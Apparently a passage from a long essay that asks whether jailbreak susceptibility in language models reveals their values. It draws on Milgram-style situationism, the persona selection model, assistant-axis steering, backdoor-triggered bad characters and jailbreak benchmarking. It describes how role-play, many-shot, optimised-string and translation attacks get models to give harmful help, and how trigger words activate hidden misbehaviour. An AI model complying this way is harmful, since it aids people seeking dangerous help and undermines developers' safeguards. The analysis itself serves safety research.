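A forum post, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, draws the more alarming conclusion that jailbreaks are evidence of inner misalignment. Inner misalignment occurs when training rewards the right behavior but the model learns some other aim that happens to produce that behavior during training. The post argues against optimists who expect capable models to adopt human values more or less by default because those values are everywhere in the training data.

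If the optimists were right, a rule against helping people cause serious harm should be among the easiest to teach a model. The rule is simple and common in human writing, and companies have a strong incentive to teach it. The post considers only blatant cases, such as recipes for nerve agents, where no rater would have rewarded compliance, so the reward was correct. Yet changing a request's language, tense or file format has been enough to get past the refusals. The author infers that models learned narrow substitutes for the rule, which produce refusals only on prompts like those in training.

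In a footnote, the author considers the objection that this is merely a failure of adversarial robustness, and replies that it doesn't fit models that seem to know the rule and break it anyway. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that attacks work by hiding the harm. But someone who knowingly breaks a rule may still hold the value behind it. A smoker who has sincerely resolved to quit may know exactly what he is doing when he lights a cigarette, and simply fail to act on a value he has. He differs from a tourist who knows about a local taboo but doesn't share it. The footnote gives no reason to think that a jailbroken model is more like the tourist than the smoker.

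In the comments, one reader argues that many jailbreaks are evidence that models do have values, because they describe unusual circumstances in which helping would be the right thing to do. The model is gullible to believe the story, but the story could hardly work on a system that didn't respond to moral reasons. Another reader doubts that most jailbreaks work this way, and a change of file format doesn't. Commenters also suggest that some attacks may make the model play a different character altogether. Jérémy Andreoletti, defending the post, replies that the safety of the whole system is what matters. He considers jailbreaks strong evidence that the well-behaved assistant doesn't reliably control what the model does, but only weak evidence that the assistant itself has the wrong values. This concedes a lot, because a claim about inner misalignment is naturally read as a claim about the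 assistant's values.

The post also describes new models as falling to attackers within days of release. By mid-2026 this was less true of the best-defended systems, partly because of external filters. That change would not much sway the post's author, who had already said that an end to jailbreaks would be only weak evidence that alignment is easy, since succeeding after years of trial and error is different from getting the right values by default.

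### Milgram's participants and jailbroken models

Philosophers have had a similar argument about people. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited members of the public for what they believed was a study of learning. Upton (2009), in *Virtue Ethics and Moral Psychology*, describes the procedure. An experimenter told each participant to give another person a stronger electric shock for each wrong answer, in thirty steps. The other person was an actor, and the shocks were fake. After a shock of 330 volts, the actor screamed and then pretended to be unconscious. Two-thirds of the participants went on to 450 volts.

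In another experiment, students at a Princeton seminary were on their way to give a talk about the Good Samaritan when they passed someone who seemed to need help. Of those with time to spare, 63% helped, compared with 10% of those in a hurry.

*Situationism* is the thesis that differences in people's situations usually explain their behavior better than character does. Gilbert Harman concluded that there is no empirical basis for believing in character traits. John Doris accepted that people have local traits, such as being compassionate when not in a hurry, but denied that most people have the broad traits we usually attribute to them.

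Harman would have to say that neither a model's earlier refusals nor its compliance after a jailbreak reveals a good or bad character. His practical advice for people is to change their situations, which for models would mean controlling who can use them and what prompts reach them. Doris could credit the model with the trait of being harmless when asked plainly. That trait would be real and would help predict what the model will do, but a questionnaire about harmlessness in general would be a poor way to measure it.

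Most philosophers who replied to Harman and Doris thought the two had attacked a caricature of character. Joel Kupperman pointed out that a virtuous person can occasionally err, and Christian Miller argued that people can have a virtue to some degree. Gopal Sreenivasan stressed how people understand their situation. For example, boys who pocketed loose change in a well-known study of honesty may not have thought of it as stealing.

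These critics can say that a model that sometimes gives way is still fairly harmless, and they would want to know how the model understood a request before counting its compliance against it. But if the model understood the request correctly and complied under slight pressure, they would have to admit that it has the trait only weakly.

*Virtue, Virtue Skepticism, and the Milgram Studies* (2007) replies differently, arguing that the situationists' own explanations of Milgram's results covertly rely on character traits. A tendency to defer to authority would be an obvious candidate. By the same reasoning, a jailbreak may reveal one trait of the model as well as the weakness of another. When a user talks a model into giving harmful help, the model's helpfulness has held up under pressure.

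Athanassoulis (2022), in *The Milgram Experiment No One (in philosophy) is Talking About*, disputes that trivial details made people obey. Milgram refined his set-up in pilot studies to produce as much pressure as possible, and changed a label on the shock machine from "LETHAL" to "XXX". The man playing the experimenter was supposed to stop after four prompts. Recordings and notes show that he urged some participants on as many as 26 times, and once switched the machine back on after a participant turned it off.

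In a version that Milgram never published, the participant had known the other person for at least two years. Only 3 of 20 obeyed to the end, compared with up to 65% when the other person was a stranger. Athanassoulis infers that friendship is a disposition strong enough to withstand the pressure. A situationist could answer that having a friend in the next room is a feature of the situation. But the pressure was much the same, and what the participants cared about evidently made a difference.

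Someone who agrees with Athanassoulis would ask how much pressure a jailbreak applied, and whether the same attack fails when something else is at stake. If the same attack got a model to write insults but not to help with nerve agents, the model would seem to care more about not helping with nerve agents, unless its developer had put stronger safeguards on that subject.

The unpublished version also raises a problem for Millière. One participant suspected that the shocks were fake but still refused, because he wouldn't risk hurting his friend. He had more reason to care than the people who obeyed, but he doesn't seem to have reasoned better. If models are like people in this respect, making them care more about harm might improve their robustness as much as teaching them to deliberate.

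### Distractors with no moral relevance

Milgram's experiments applied heavy pressure, so they can't show that trivial influences change what people do. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested whether such influences change what language models do. They collected 60 distractors, half short texts and half images, with equal numbers of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. One unpleasant text describes a drunk stranger at a railway station who smells bad and tugs at your sleeve. The text has no bearing on the moral question that follows it.

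In the main experiment, the researchers put a text before each of 687 scenarios with a clearly preferable action, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run or ignoring them. The model then chose between two actions. Where one action followed a moral rule and the other broke it, they calculated

probability of moral action = *p*(follows rule) / [*p*(follows rule) + *p*(breaks rule)]

from the probabilities that the model assigned to its two possible answers. The averages were as follows.

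| Model | No text | Neutral text | Unpleasant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

Shaw and colleagues emphasise that distractors can shift moral judgments by over 30%. That figure comes from the small Llama model, and about two-thirds of its drop also occurred with neutral text, so any long preamble may confuse it. Qwen3's results are cleaner evidence that mood matters, since neutral text did not lower its score and unpleasant text lowered it by 12 points. The score of GPT-4.1, by far the most capable of the four models, hardly changed.

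The researchers also asked models to judge other people's conduct in 500 everyday situations. Unpleasant text raised the average probability that Qwen3 would call an action wrong from 12% to 33%, compared with 17% for neutral text. Images had much weaker effects than text, never more than about two percentage points in the choice scenarios. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help and made some more sensitive. Letting them reason first reduced the effect in the clear-cut scenarios but didn't remove it.

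Qwen3's reasoning suggests another explanation for some of this, because it was about what someone in a bad mood would be *likely* to do. The distractors are written in the second person, and the question is about what "you" would do, so the model may have been predicting the behavior of a character in a story. If so, its answers are weaker evidence of its own values.

None of these texts was an attack, and none of the models had to refuse anything. But if values that give way under pressure are shallow, values that give way when a model reads about a bad smell are even shallower. By that test, the small models did badly in places and GPT-4.1 did well, which makes it hard to generalize about language models.

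### Whether people would pass the same test

The most serious difficulty for this view is that most people would fail its standard. It would imply that two-thirds of Milgram's participants did not value sparing a stranger from agony, and that most of the seminarians in a hurry did not value helping, on the day they were to speak about the Good Samaritan. Some philosophers accept a similar conclusion. Peter Vranas argues that most people would behave admirably in many situations and disgracefully in many others, so their character overall is neither good, bad nor in between. But if ordinary decent people don't fully hold their values, saying the same of a language model is hardly a criticism.

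Defenders of the view can reply that models fail under less pressure than people do. Milgram needed a laboratory, an actor, a convincing machine and a colleague who kept urging participants to continue. Some models give dangerous help to anyone who claims in a sentence to be a safety researcher. Millière adds that people mostly fail when something stops them from deliberating, and that training helps, since officials who handle state secrets are remarkably hard to manipulate. A model's failures are harder to excuse because it is never tired or short of time.

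A model's failures are also more repeatable than a person's. Milgram's participants could go home, think about what they had done and refuse the next time, but a successful jailbreak may keep working on every copy of a model until the developer intervenes. That makes the failure look more like a missing commitment than a lapse.

A jailbreak's repeatability is weaker evidence than it seems, though. Attackers can usually start a new conversation after each refusal, and the model won't remember the last one. Suppose Milgram could have erased a participant's memory after every refusal and tried a new script, hundreds of times. Very few people would have held out, and the script that finally worked would have worked again the next day. We would blame much of their compliance on the memory erasure rather than on their values.

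The small amount of pressure needed to make a model fail is better evidence, but that amount varies enormously between models. An assistant that yields to one unsupported sentence has done worse than most people would. The newer system in the UK AI Security Institute's comparison resisted an expert for more than seven hours, far longer than Milgram's sessions, although its external filters may be part of the reason.

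## The view that an attack replaces the character instead of corrupting it

The two views described so far assume that the same agent answers a value questionnaire and later gives way to an attack. A third view instead holds that a language model can play many characters, that the helpful assistant is only the one it usually plays, and that an attack may bring out another. Questionnaire answers could then describe the assistant accurately but predict behavior under attack poorly, because a different character would be answering the attacker.

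### How a model comes to play an assistant

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out the theory behind this view in *The Persona Selection Model*, though they don't claim to have originated it. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Much of that text is by or about people, so predicting it well requires some grasp of what people believe and want. In one of their examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of both characters' motives. Marks and colleagues use the term "personas" for the characters a model learns to simulate this way.

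Later training refines one persona, the Assistant. Every response that developers reward is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. This would explain why models trained to slip security flaws into code sometimes start to express a wish to harm people, since someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. This change did not appear when researchers had the training prompts ask explicitly for insecure code, in which case writing it showed only that the Assistant follows instructions.

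People who use a chat assistant mostly interact with this character. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to attribute values to the Assistant, as a reader attributes motives to David, even if we doubt that the underlying model has values.

The forum version, *the persona selection model*, also states the theory in terms of probability. Pretraining gives the model a distribution over personas, which later training and then the prompt can update. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training leaves odds of 10,000 to 1 in favor of an Assistant who refuses harmful requests over one who grants them all. An attacker then fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying, each twice as likely if the Assistant is the compliant kind. Fourteen examples multiply the odds of a compliant Assistant by 2^14, or 16,384, which makes it the more likely of the two. If training had left odds of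 100 million to 1, the attacker would still need only 27 examples. The post likewise explains such attacks as overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with everything.

### What an attack does to the assistant

The theory fits role-play attacks best. If a prompt tells the model to play a criminal and it does, the Assistant's view of crime hasn't changed. A commenter under *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* argues that only personas have preferences, so asking whether a whole model is aligned is like asking whether the human race is left-handed.

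Attacks that supply many examples of compliance are harder to classify, because they make a different version of the Assistant more probable without naming another character. One could call the result a new character or a corrupted version of the old one. The theory doesn't settle which, because it doesn't assume that the Assistant is a single, coherent persona.

Optimised strings of near-gibberish are even harder to explain this way. Marks and colleagues doubt that a model treats such a string as evidence about the Assistant's character. They think the string exploits bugs in the underlying model, which keeps portraying the Assistant, but badly, as a novelist might if someone got him drunk. This is similar to the security view's drugged nurse, except that the attack impairs the character's author rather than the character directly.

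One commenter on the post asks why the attack must make the author drunk rather than persuade it. Perhaps the string convinces the model that the Assistant now gives in to a desire to please. Another suggestion, which its proponent calls unproven, is that networks store concepts in overlapping ways when those concepts never occur together in training, and that an attack can make them interfere. If the attack persuades the author, other things about the character should change too, whereas interference need not change them.

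With so many readings available, the theory risks fitting any jailbreak after the fact. A critic in the same comments makes this complaint about the insecure-code results, arguing that the theory could also have explained the models staying benign, because most people who write insecure code are well-meaning amateurs. A defender replies that the code in the experiment looked deliberately sabotaged. That answer is reasonable for that experiment, but the theory still needs falsifiable predictions about jailbreaks.

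### The assistant's values and the stability of the role

If an attack can replace the assistant, a model's behavior depends on both how good the assistant's values are and how firmly the model stays in that role. In a simplified form, the chance that an attack obtains harmful help is

P(harm) = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

Here *s* is the probability that the model stays in the assistant's role, *a* is the probability that the assistant helps, and *b* is the probability that the replacement character helps. If *s* is 50%, *a* is 1% and *b* is 80%, the attack succeeds 40.5% of the time. Making the assistant ten times less likely to help lowers this only to 40.05%, while raising *s* to 75% lowers it to about 21%. Susceptibility to role-play attacks would then mostly measure how stable the role is, whereas a questionnaire given to the assistant measures its values.

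In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction between constructing a persona and stabilising it, and they introduce a way to measure stability. They had three open models answer questions in 275 roles, such as lawyer, bard and ghost, and averaged each model's internal activity for each role. In all three models, the roles varied mainly along a range from fantastical characters to consultants and reviewers, with the default assistant near the professional end. The Assistant Axis is the direction from a model's average activity across roles to its activity as the default assistant.

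They then tried 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks. These obtained harmful answers between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question asked plainly. To hold the models in their role, they adjusted the activity *h* at several layers by the rule

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

where *v* is the axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ measures how assistant-like the activity is, and τ is a threshold. The rule does nothing above the threshold and lifts the activity back to it from below. In the two models where they tuned this method, it cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability.

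This is good evidence that stability matters, because the researchers changed susceptibility without retraining the assistant's values. But it doesn't fully separate the two quantities, because the assistant's end of the axis seems to encode some of its harmlessness, so the adjustment may have strengthened the values along with the role. The character that takes over also matters, since a model playing a demon gives more harmful answers than one playing an angel, even though both characters are about equally far from the assistant. None of the models was among the most capable of its time, and none used step-by-step reasoning.

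In one conversation, the user told Qwen 3 to play a broker of inside information, and it answered a series of unethical questions. After the user asked for ordinary explanations, its activity drifted back towards the assistant's range, and it then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. This is roughly what one would expect if the attack had replaced the assistant character rather than corrupted it. Models also drifted out of the assistant role without an attacker, in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature.

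When the researchers replayed the broker conversation with the adjustment on, Qwen still accepted the role but refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives. An actor can likewise play a poisoner without giving the audience a working recipe. This makes it harder to say that stability is unrelated to character, because if an assistant can play a villain and keep its own standards, losing them in the role looks like a weakness of the assistant. Methods such as Open Character Training try to make a model hold its persona more deeply.

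Marks and colleagues also consider the possibility that a mechanism outside every persona selects which one the model plays. Whether the assistant persona stays in place would then depend on that mechanism, so the assistant could not be blamed for being replaced. They are unsure how much of a model's behavior comes from outside its personas.

They also found that harmlessness can extend beyond the assistant character. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document with instructions for making a biological weapon, with no user or assistant in the text, and the model changed the subject every time. Training had apparently affected more than one character, which would lower *b* as well as *a* in the formula.

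### Character as a latent variable

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's character can explain several kinds of failure at once. A latent variable is one that researchers can't observe directly but infer from its effects. Su and colleagues treat character as a lasting disposition that a model acquires in training, and a persona as its outward expression in a given conversation.

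The researchers used two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. They trained copies of the models on GPT-5's answers to everyday questions about health, careers and car maintenance, written in the style of an evil, a sycophantic or a hallucinating assistant. For comparison, they trained other copies on answers that were merely wrong. The evil answers produced strong and general misalignment but left the models' scores on a knowledge test almost unchanged. The wrong answers lowered those scores but produced almost no misalignment. This suggests that the models learned a disposition and not just a set of errors.

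The researchers then gave the models 100 malicious instructions wrapped in prompts that matched one of the three characters. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained usable harmful content. At most 1% of the attacks succeeded before the character training, and 45% to 81% succeeded after it.

Some copies learned to adopt a bad character only in response to a trigger, such as a rare word at the start of the prompt. They refused 92% to 97% of malicious requests without the trigger, so a test of default safety would have found little wrong with them. When the trigger was present, the matching attacks succeeded 44% to 95% of the time.

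To look for a shared cause, Su and colleagues measured activity in Qwen2.5 along an "evil" direction, derived with an existing method for finding personality traits inside a model. Training on evil answers shifted activity along this direction. The trigger raised it sharply, and successful jailbreaks raised it too, while malicious requests that failed to jailbreak the model left it near its normal level. The same internal representation was therefore active in broad misalignment, triggered misbehavior and jailbreaks.

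The overlap is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the representation caused the jailbreaks to succeed. The researchers averaged activity over each response, and a response full of malicious advice might activate an "evil" direction however the attacker obtained it. Training on thousands of compliant answers could also have weakened refusals in general, which would help explain why even models trained on the hallucinating character were so vulnerable. The original models, without this training, resisted nearly all of these attacks. The study therefore shows that an attack can activate a bad character that training has put there, but it doesn't show that ordinary jailbreaks of ordinary assistants work this way.

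### What the view predicts

If a role-play attack replaces the assistant character, it should change many traits at once. A model playing a ruthless criminal should also become less honest and less kind, even in answers unrelated to the harmful request. The values it states on a questionnaire during the attack should change too. An attack that exploits a bug could change only whether the model complies.

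Models' questionnaire answers change with the role they play. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave 15 models a moral questionnaire in 100 ordinary roles. On a scale from 0 to 5, the typical spread between roles was roughly 0.7 to 1 point per question, and it was similar for every developer's models. Models differed far more in how consistently they answered within a single role, by a factor of about 33, and this consistency had almost no correlation with how much the role changed their answers (−.03). A model can therefore give very steady answers as itself and still change them as much as any other model when it takes on a role.

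These roles weren't attacks. The result also shows a limit of the prediction, because a model playing a villain may answer as a villain would and still refuse to help with a real crime. To support the replacement view, the model's answers would have to shift more when an attack succeeds than when it fails, and more under role-play than under an optimised string that works equally often.

As early as 2023, Huang, Wang and colleagues gave questionnaires to a jailbroken GPT-4 in *Who is ChatGPT?*. They used a cipher-based attack to test what they called the intrinsic nature of language models, and they saw a jailbreak as removing a mask. On the replacement view, it may only swap one mask for another, and the answers would describe the new character. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) extends such comparisons to models whose refusals researchers have removed.

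Some evidence from inside models fits the prediction for role-play. In one experiment in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), strengthening a model's internal refusal signal left a role-play attack with a 38% success rate, and also suppressing the persona lowered it to 17.5%. Suppressing only the persona left the rate at 79.5%, so the persona explains only part of the attack's success. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) likewise found that a compliant persona can keep two small models from expressing a refusal.

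### Attacks with no change of persona

The main objection to this view is that many jailbreaks seem to involve no other character. The commenter who compared alignment to left-handedness concedes this about sad, false stories, which work by tricking the assistant itself and leave its role intact.

Andreoletti replies that the safety of the whole model is what matters. He splits the optimists' position into two claims. The first is that it is easy to train an aligned persona, and the second is that it is easy to make this persona so dominant that hardly any other appears, even under attack. He thinks jailbreaks count mainly against the second claim, but attacks that involve no change of persona make him somewhat doubtful of the first too. The commenter agrees that dominance has proved hard to achieve, and cites the work of Lu and colleagues as progress.

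Andreoletti is right about safety, since a victim gains nothing from learning that a different persona gave the instructions. But someone interpreting a questionnaire still needs to know which persona complied. If the assistant was conned, its answers left out how easily it believes people. If another character took over, the answers may have been a complete description of the assistant, but the assistant wasn't the character that complied.

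## Is jailbreak susceptibility one measurable trait?

The three views differ on how a model's jailbreak resistance relates to its values, but they all depend on the model having some definite level of resistance. If a model's score depended mainly on the attack, the number of tries or the judge, there would be no single quantity for stated values to predict. Noise in the score would also make resistance look less related to values than it is, as Spearman's formula implies.

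Some variation in a model's attack success rate does no harm, though. Students get lower marks in a hard exam than in an easy one, but if the same students do best in both, the exams may well measure the same ability. Whether models keep the same order therefore matters more than whether their success rates change.

### Changing the judge or the number of tries

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests, and judged the answers in three ways. A keyword check counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A classifier trained on human preferences scored the answers for risk. A larger language model used published criteria to judge whether each answer refused and, if not, how specific and convincing it was.

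One of the attacks translates requests into languages that are rare in training data. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases by the keyword check, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by the written criteria. It ranked first of the eight attacks by the first two measures and last by the third. The results differ because of answers that neither refused the request nor helped with it. In 31 of 50 answers from one model, the model only translated the request back into English.

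The number of tries can also reverse a comparison. An attack that keeps rewording the request beat one that wraps it in fiction by 64% to 32%, but it had up to 25 responses per request and the fictional one had a single response. When both had at most five, the fictional attack won by 66% to 16%. (The rewording attack also lost four of its five starting points, so the number of tries may not be the whole cause.)

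As earlier experiments found, even unaltered requests succeed if someone asks often enough. Llama 2 7B gave no harmful answers when Nguyen and colleagues made each of the 50 plain requests once. When they made each request 100 times, half of the requests got at least one harmful answer by the written criteria, all of them did by the keyword check, and about 42% did by an informal reading of the answers.

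Nguyen and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly what counts as success, report how many tries and how much computation each attack used, and give unaltered requests the same number of tries for comparison. They also ask researchers to check judges against human labels and to show how success grows with the number of tries. They advise against reducing the results to one figure, because compliance, severity, the resources an attack uses and sensitivity to settings can vary separately.

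These are good reasons to distrust a bare success rate. But the reversals they found were between attacks, not between models. Averaged over the eight attacks, their results put the three models in the same order whichever judge one uses:

| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 8B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword check | 45% | 74% | 87% |
| Trained classifier | 15% | 18% | 28% |
| Written criteria | 10% | 23% | 47% |

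Three models is a very small sample, but a much larger one points the same way. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) measured jailbreak success rates for 79 models in two ways, with a keyword check and with a language model as judge. The two sets of rates correlated at .86.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with human labels for 6,642 answers and finds that the judges do only slightly better than chance on average. This probably understates their accuracy in ordinary use, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already marked as harmful. That excluded most plain refusals, which are easy to classify. More worryingly, a judge's accuracy depends on the combination of attack and model. An attack that generates thousands of variants and keeps the highest-scoring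 one will select for answers that the judge wrongly marks as harmful, and some models' styles of answering produce more of these errors than others. Such errors could change the ranking of models with similar scores.

### The cost of breaking a model

Suppose one model writes a defamatory article at the first request and another refuses nine times before complying on the tenth. With a limit of ten tries, both have an attack success rate of 100%. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, use this example to argue that researchers should measure how much work an attacker has to do, as people who test locks and ciphers have long done.

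Their unit of work is computation, because tries are not comparable between attacks. In one try, an attack that optimises a string of text evaluates 128 candidate strings, whereas an attack that uses a stock template just sends a message. The cost of reaching 50% risk is

*C*₅₀ = the smallest *C*(*k*) for which *R*(*k*) ≥ 50%

where *R*(*k*) is the share of harmful requests that have succeeded within *k* tries, and *C*(*k*) is the average computation spent per request up to that point. The total includes the work of the target model, the judge and any other model that helps the attacker. Ehghaghi and colleagues report it in teraflops, or trillions of arithmetic operations. If fewer than half the requests succeed within ten tries, they set the cost to infinity.

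Researchers tested small open models with three attacks: optimised strings, a second model that rewrites the request after each refusal, and stock templates. They repeated the tests on a second benchmark. For each attack, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks was between .98 and 1.00, where 1 means the two orders are the same and 0 means they are unrelated.

That is impressive, but the two benchmarks share some of their requests, and the models, attacks and judge were the same both times. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this is closer to reliability than to convergent validity. It shows that the effect of a given attack is a stable property of a model, but not whether the effects of different attacks reflect the same property.

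A comparison of Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with extra safety training, suggests that they don't entirely. The costs of reaching 50% risk on the second benchmark were as follows.

| Attack | Before safety training | After safety training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by a second model | 37.6 | 59.1 | +57% |
| Stock templates | 24.2 | 29.4 | +21% |
| Optimised strings | never reached 50% | 233.3 | less robust |

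The same training made one attack much harder and another slightly harder, but it made the third, which uses optimised strings, more effective. Within ten tries, these strings succeeded on 28% of requests before the training and 63% after it. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this increase to the training data, which contained adversarial prompts in ordinary language and nothing like an optimised string. Whatever the cause, a single scale of robustness can't describe the effect of this training.

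The effect of model size also varies by attack type. Between the smallest and largest of three Qwen2.5 models, the cost of optimised strings rose twentyfold on the first benchmark, while the cost of templates rose less than threefold.

Other changes do affect every attack alike, and in those cases robustness looks much more like one trait. Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The copy from the first stage, in which the model learned to imitate good answers, withstood all three attacks best. Two further stages, which rewarded preferred or correct answers, left the model weaker against all three. The attacks' success rate within ten tries rose from 31% to 54% for optimised strings, from 42% to 79% for rewriting and from 50% to 90% for templates.

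### Ordinary instructions that change the result

A model's robustness can also depend on instructions unrelated to safety. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models with three attacks. They prepared the attack prompts against each model in its default state, then sent the same prompts again after changing only the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. Five system prompts each described a personality, such as agreeable or conscientious.

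The largest increase was in Llama 2 7B, where one attack's success rate rose from 2% by default to 58% when the system prompt described a conscientious character. The success rate of a different attack on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to 2% when the character was agreeable. Harmful requests without an attack never succeeded in any condition, so a safety test that used no attacks would have missed these changes.

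Park and colleagues emphasise that in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality had a higher success rate than the default. That count proves little, because if the six conditions differed only by chance, the default would have the highest rate about one time in six, and another condition would beat it in 17 or 18 of the 21 combinations. The size of the largest changes is better evidence, since chance is very unlikely to turn 2% into 58% with 50 requests.

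The effect also seems to be systematic, at least in Llama 2 13B, the model they examined most closely. When they reworded each personality description ten times, the personality described explained about 74% of the variation in attack success. Practical roles also mattered. The same attack on this model succeeded 14% of the time by default, 4% when the system prompt gave the model the role of a performance engineer and 64% when it gave the model the role of a philosophy tutor. Beyer and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in Llama 3.1 8B, where optimised strings succeeded 77% of the time with the recommended template but only 47% without a system message.

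These results don't clearly support the view that attacks work by displacing the assistant character, because the big increase depended on both the attack and the requests. If the conscientious character were simply less committed to harmlessness, the other two attacks should have succeeded more often too, but their success rates against Llama 2 7B hardly changed. On two other sets of requests, the attack with the big increase never succeeded against the same model under any of the six system prompts. Those tests used a keyword check, which tends to overcount successes, so the zeros are credible.

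A single measurement in the default state can therefore misrepresent how a model will perform in use. But some models were much steadier than others. Vicuna 7B, for instance, varied by only a few points under two of the attacks, partly because those attacks nearly always succeeded and left little room for change.

### One dimension across topics and languages

The best evidence for a single trait comes from Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*. They tested 16 commercial models from five developers on 315 harmful requests, each in ten languages. They ran most models at several settings for how varied the answers should be, for 61 configurations in total. They collected ten answers per configuration to each request in each language, or about 1.9 million responses.

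They then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions, or factors, that could explain why scores rise and fall together. Each factor has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the variation it accounts for. Researchers often treat data as having one main dimension if the largest eigenvalue is more than three times the next one. Here the ratio was 7.37. A model that refused to help with theft, for example, was also likely to refuse requests about weapons or fraud.

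This justified giving each model a single robustness score, which they estimated with a model from educational testing:

P(safe answer) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ converts any number into a probability. The model's general robustness is θ, and δ adjusts it for the language. The opposing terms are β, how hard the request is to refuse; γ, how much harder to refuse the language makes every request; and τ, any extra difficulty of that request in that language. The factor α is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. When Zhang and colleagues split the data in half, the two estimates of θ correlated at .995, which is very high reliability for a measurement of behavior.

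A model can be safer in some languages than in others even if susceptibility is a single dimension. In 22 of the 61 configurations, English produced more harmful answers than any other language, contrary to the usual finding that safety training works best in English. The formula allows for such differences through δ.

The result has some weaknesses. On a second set of requests, the ratio was 3.31, barely above the threshold, and Zhang and colleagues call that case borderline. The 61 configurations are also far from independent, since different settings of the same model gave nearly the same robustness score. Much of the variation came from Grok models, which failed on 5% to 28% of requests, while no other developer's models failed on more than 12%. A dominant factor may therefore partly reflect the difference between Grok and the other models.

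Helm and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with more models and a different method. They measured how similarly models answered a set of prompts, then predicted each model's attack success rate from the rates of the models that answered most like it. Answers to prompts about one kind of harm predicted success rates for other kinds. Answers to harmless prompts worked about as well as answers to a typical harmful category, which suggests that models have a general tendency in how they respond to requests. The predictions usually beat the average for other models from the same developer, so similar safety training within a model family doesn't seem to fully explain the result, even though harmless answers could reveal a model's family.

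Neither study, however, varied the kind of attack. Helm and colleagues took all their prompts from one collection, using the last message of each adversarial conversation. Judging by the examples that Zhang and colleagues print, most of their requests were disguised only by the language they were written in, so the English versions come close to measuring default safety. Factor analysis can find only dimensions along which the data vary. Data from one kind of attack could therefore show a single trait across all topics of request without showing whether models that resist that attack also resist others.

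A model's susceptibility can also differ between topics. The expert attackers described earlier needed thirty times longer to jailbreak one model on biological misuse than on other subjects. In Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, the effort needed to reach 50% risk with templates varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, and safety training had made the model easier to exploit for cybercrime but harder to exploit for harassment. A developer can evidently change a model's susceptibility on certain topics separately from the rest by concentrating training on them.

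### How far rankings survive a change of attack

Ehghaghi and colleagues published how much effort different attacks needed to break nine models, so the attacks can be compared directly. On their first benchmark, rewriting and templates ranked the models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of .97. The ranking from optimised strings correlated less well with those from templates (.78) and rewriting (.67). Nearly all of the disagreement comes from Qwen3-4B. Optimised strings never reached a 50% success rate against it, while the other attacks broke it with fairly little effort. Without Qwen3-4B, all three correlations are at least .95. Agreement is easy to get with this set of models, though, because it includes one with no safety training and another that is tiny, and almost any attack would rank those two as the weakest.

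The rankings of Park and colleagues' seven models agree less from one attack to another. With the models in their default state, the rank correlations between pairs of attacks are .80, .70 and .41, and with only seven models, only the .80 is distinguishable from zero. Mistral 7B, for example, was the weakest of the seven against one attack, which succeeded on 98% of requests, but the third most robust against another, which succeeded on 8%.

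An even lower correlation comes from *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), which tested seven small open models with several families of attack. Depending on the model, hypothetical framing succeeded between 18% and 94% of the time, and obfuscation between 56% and 72%. The rank correlation between the two success rates is .11. But each rate rests on 50 prompts, so a rate near 60% has a standard error of about 7 points. The seven obfuscation rates have a standard deviation of only about 5 points, so their order may be due entirely to chance. The data do show that these models differed far more in how they handled hypothetical framing than in how they handled obfuscation. Most of the answers that counted as successes were only partly harmful.

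Tests with more attacks show both the unevenness and the common element more clearly. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reports 30 attacks on ten models, all scored by the same judge. Some newer models resisted most attacks but failed badly against a few, while every attack succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo at least half the time. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) found that four developers' models kept the same order from one generation to the next, with Claude the most resistant and Pixtral the least. The prompt mattered more than the model, but this doesn't count against a common trait, since exam questions can also differ more in difficulty than students do in ability.

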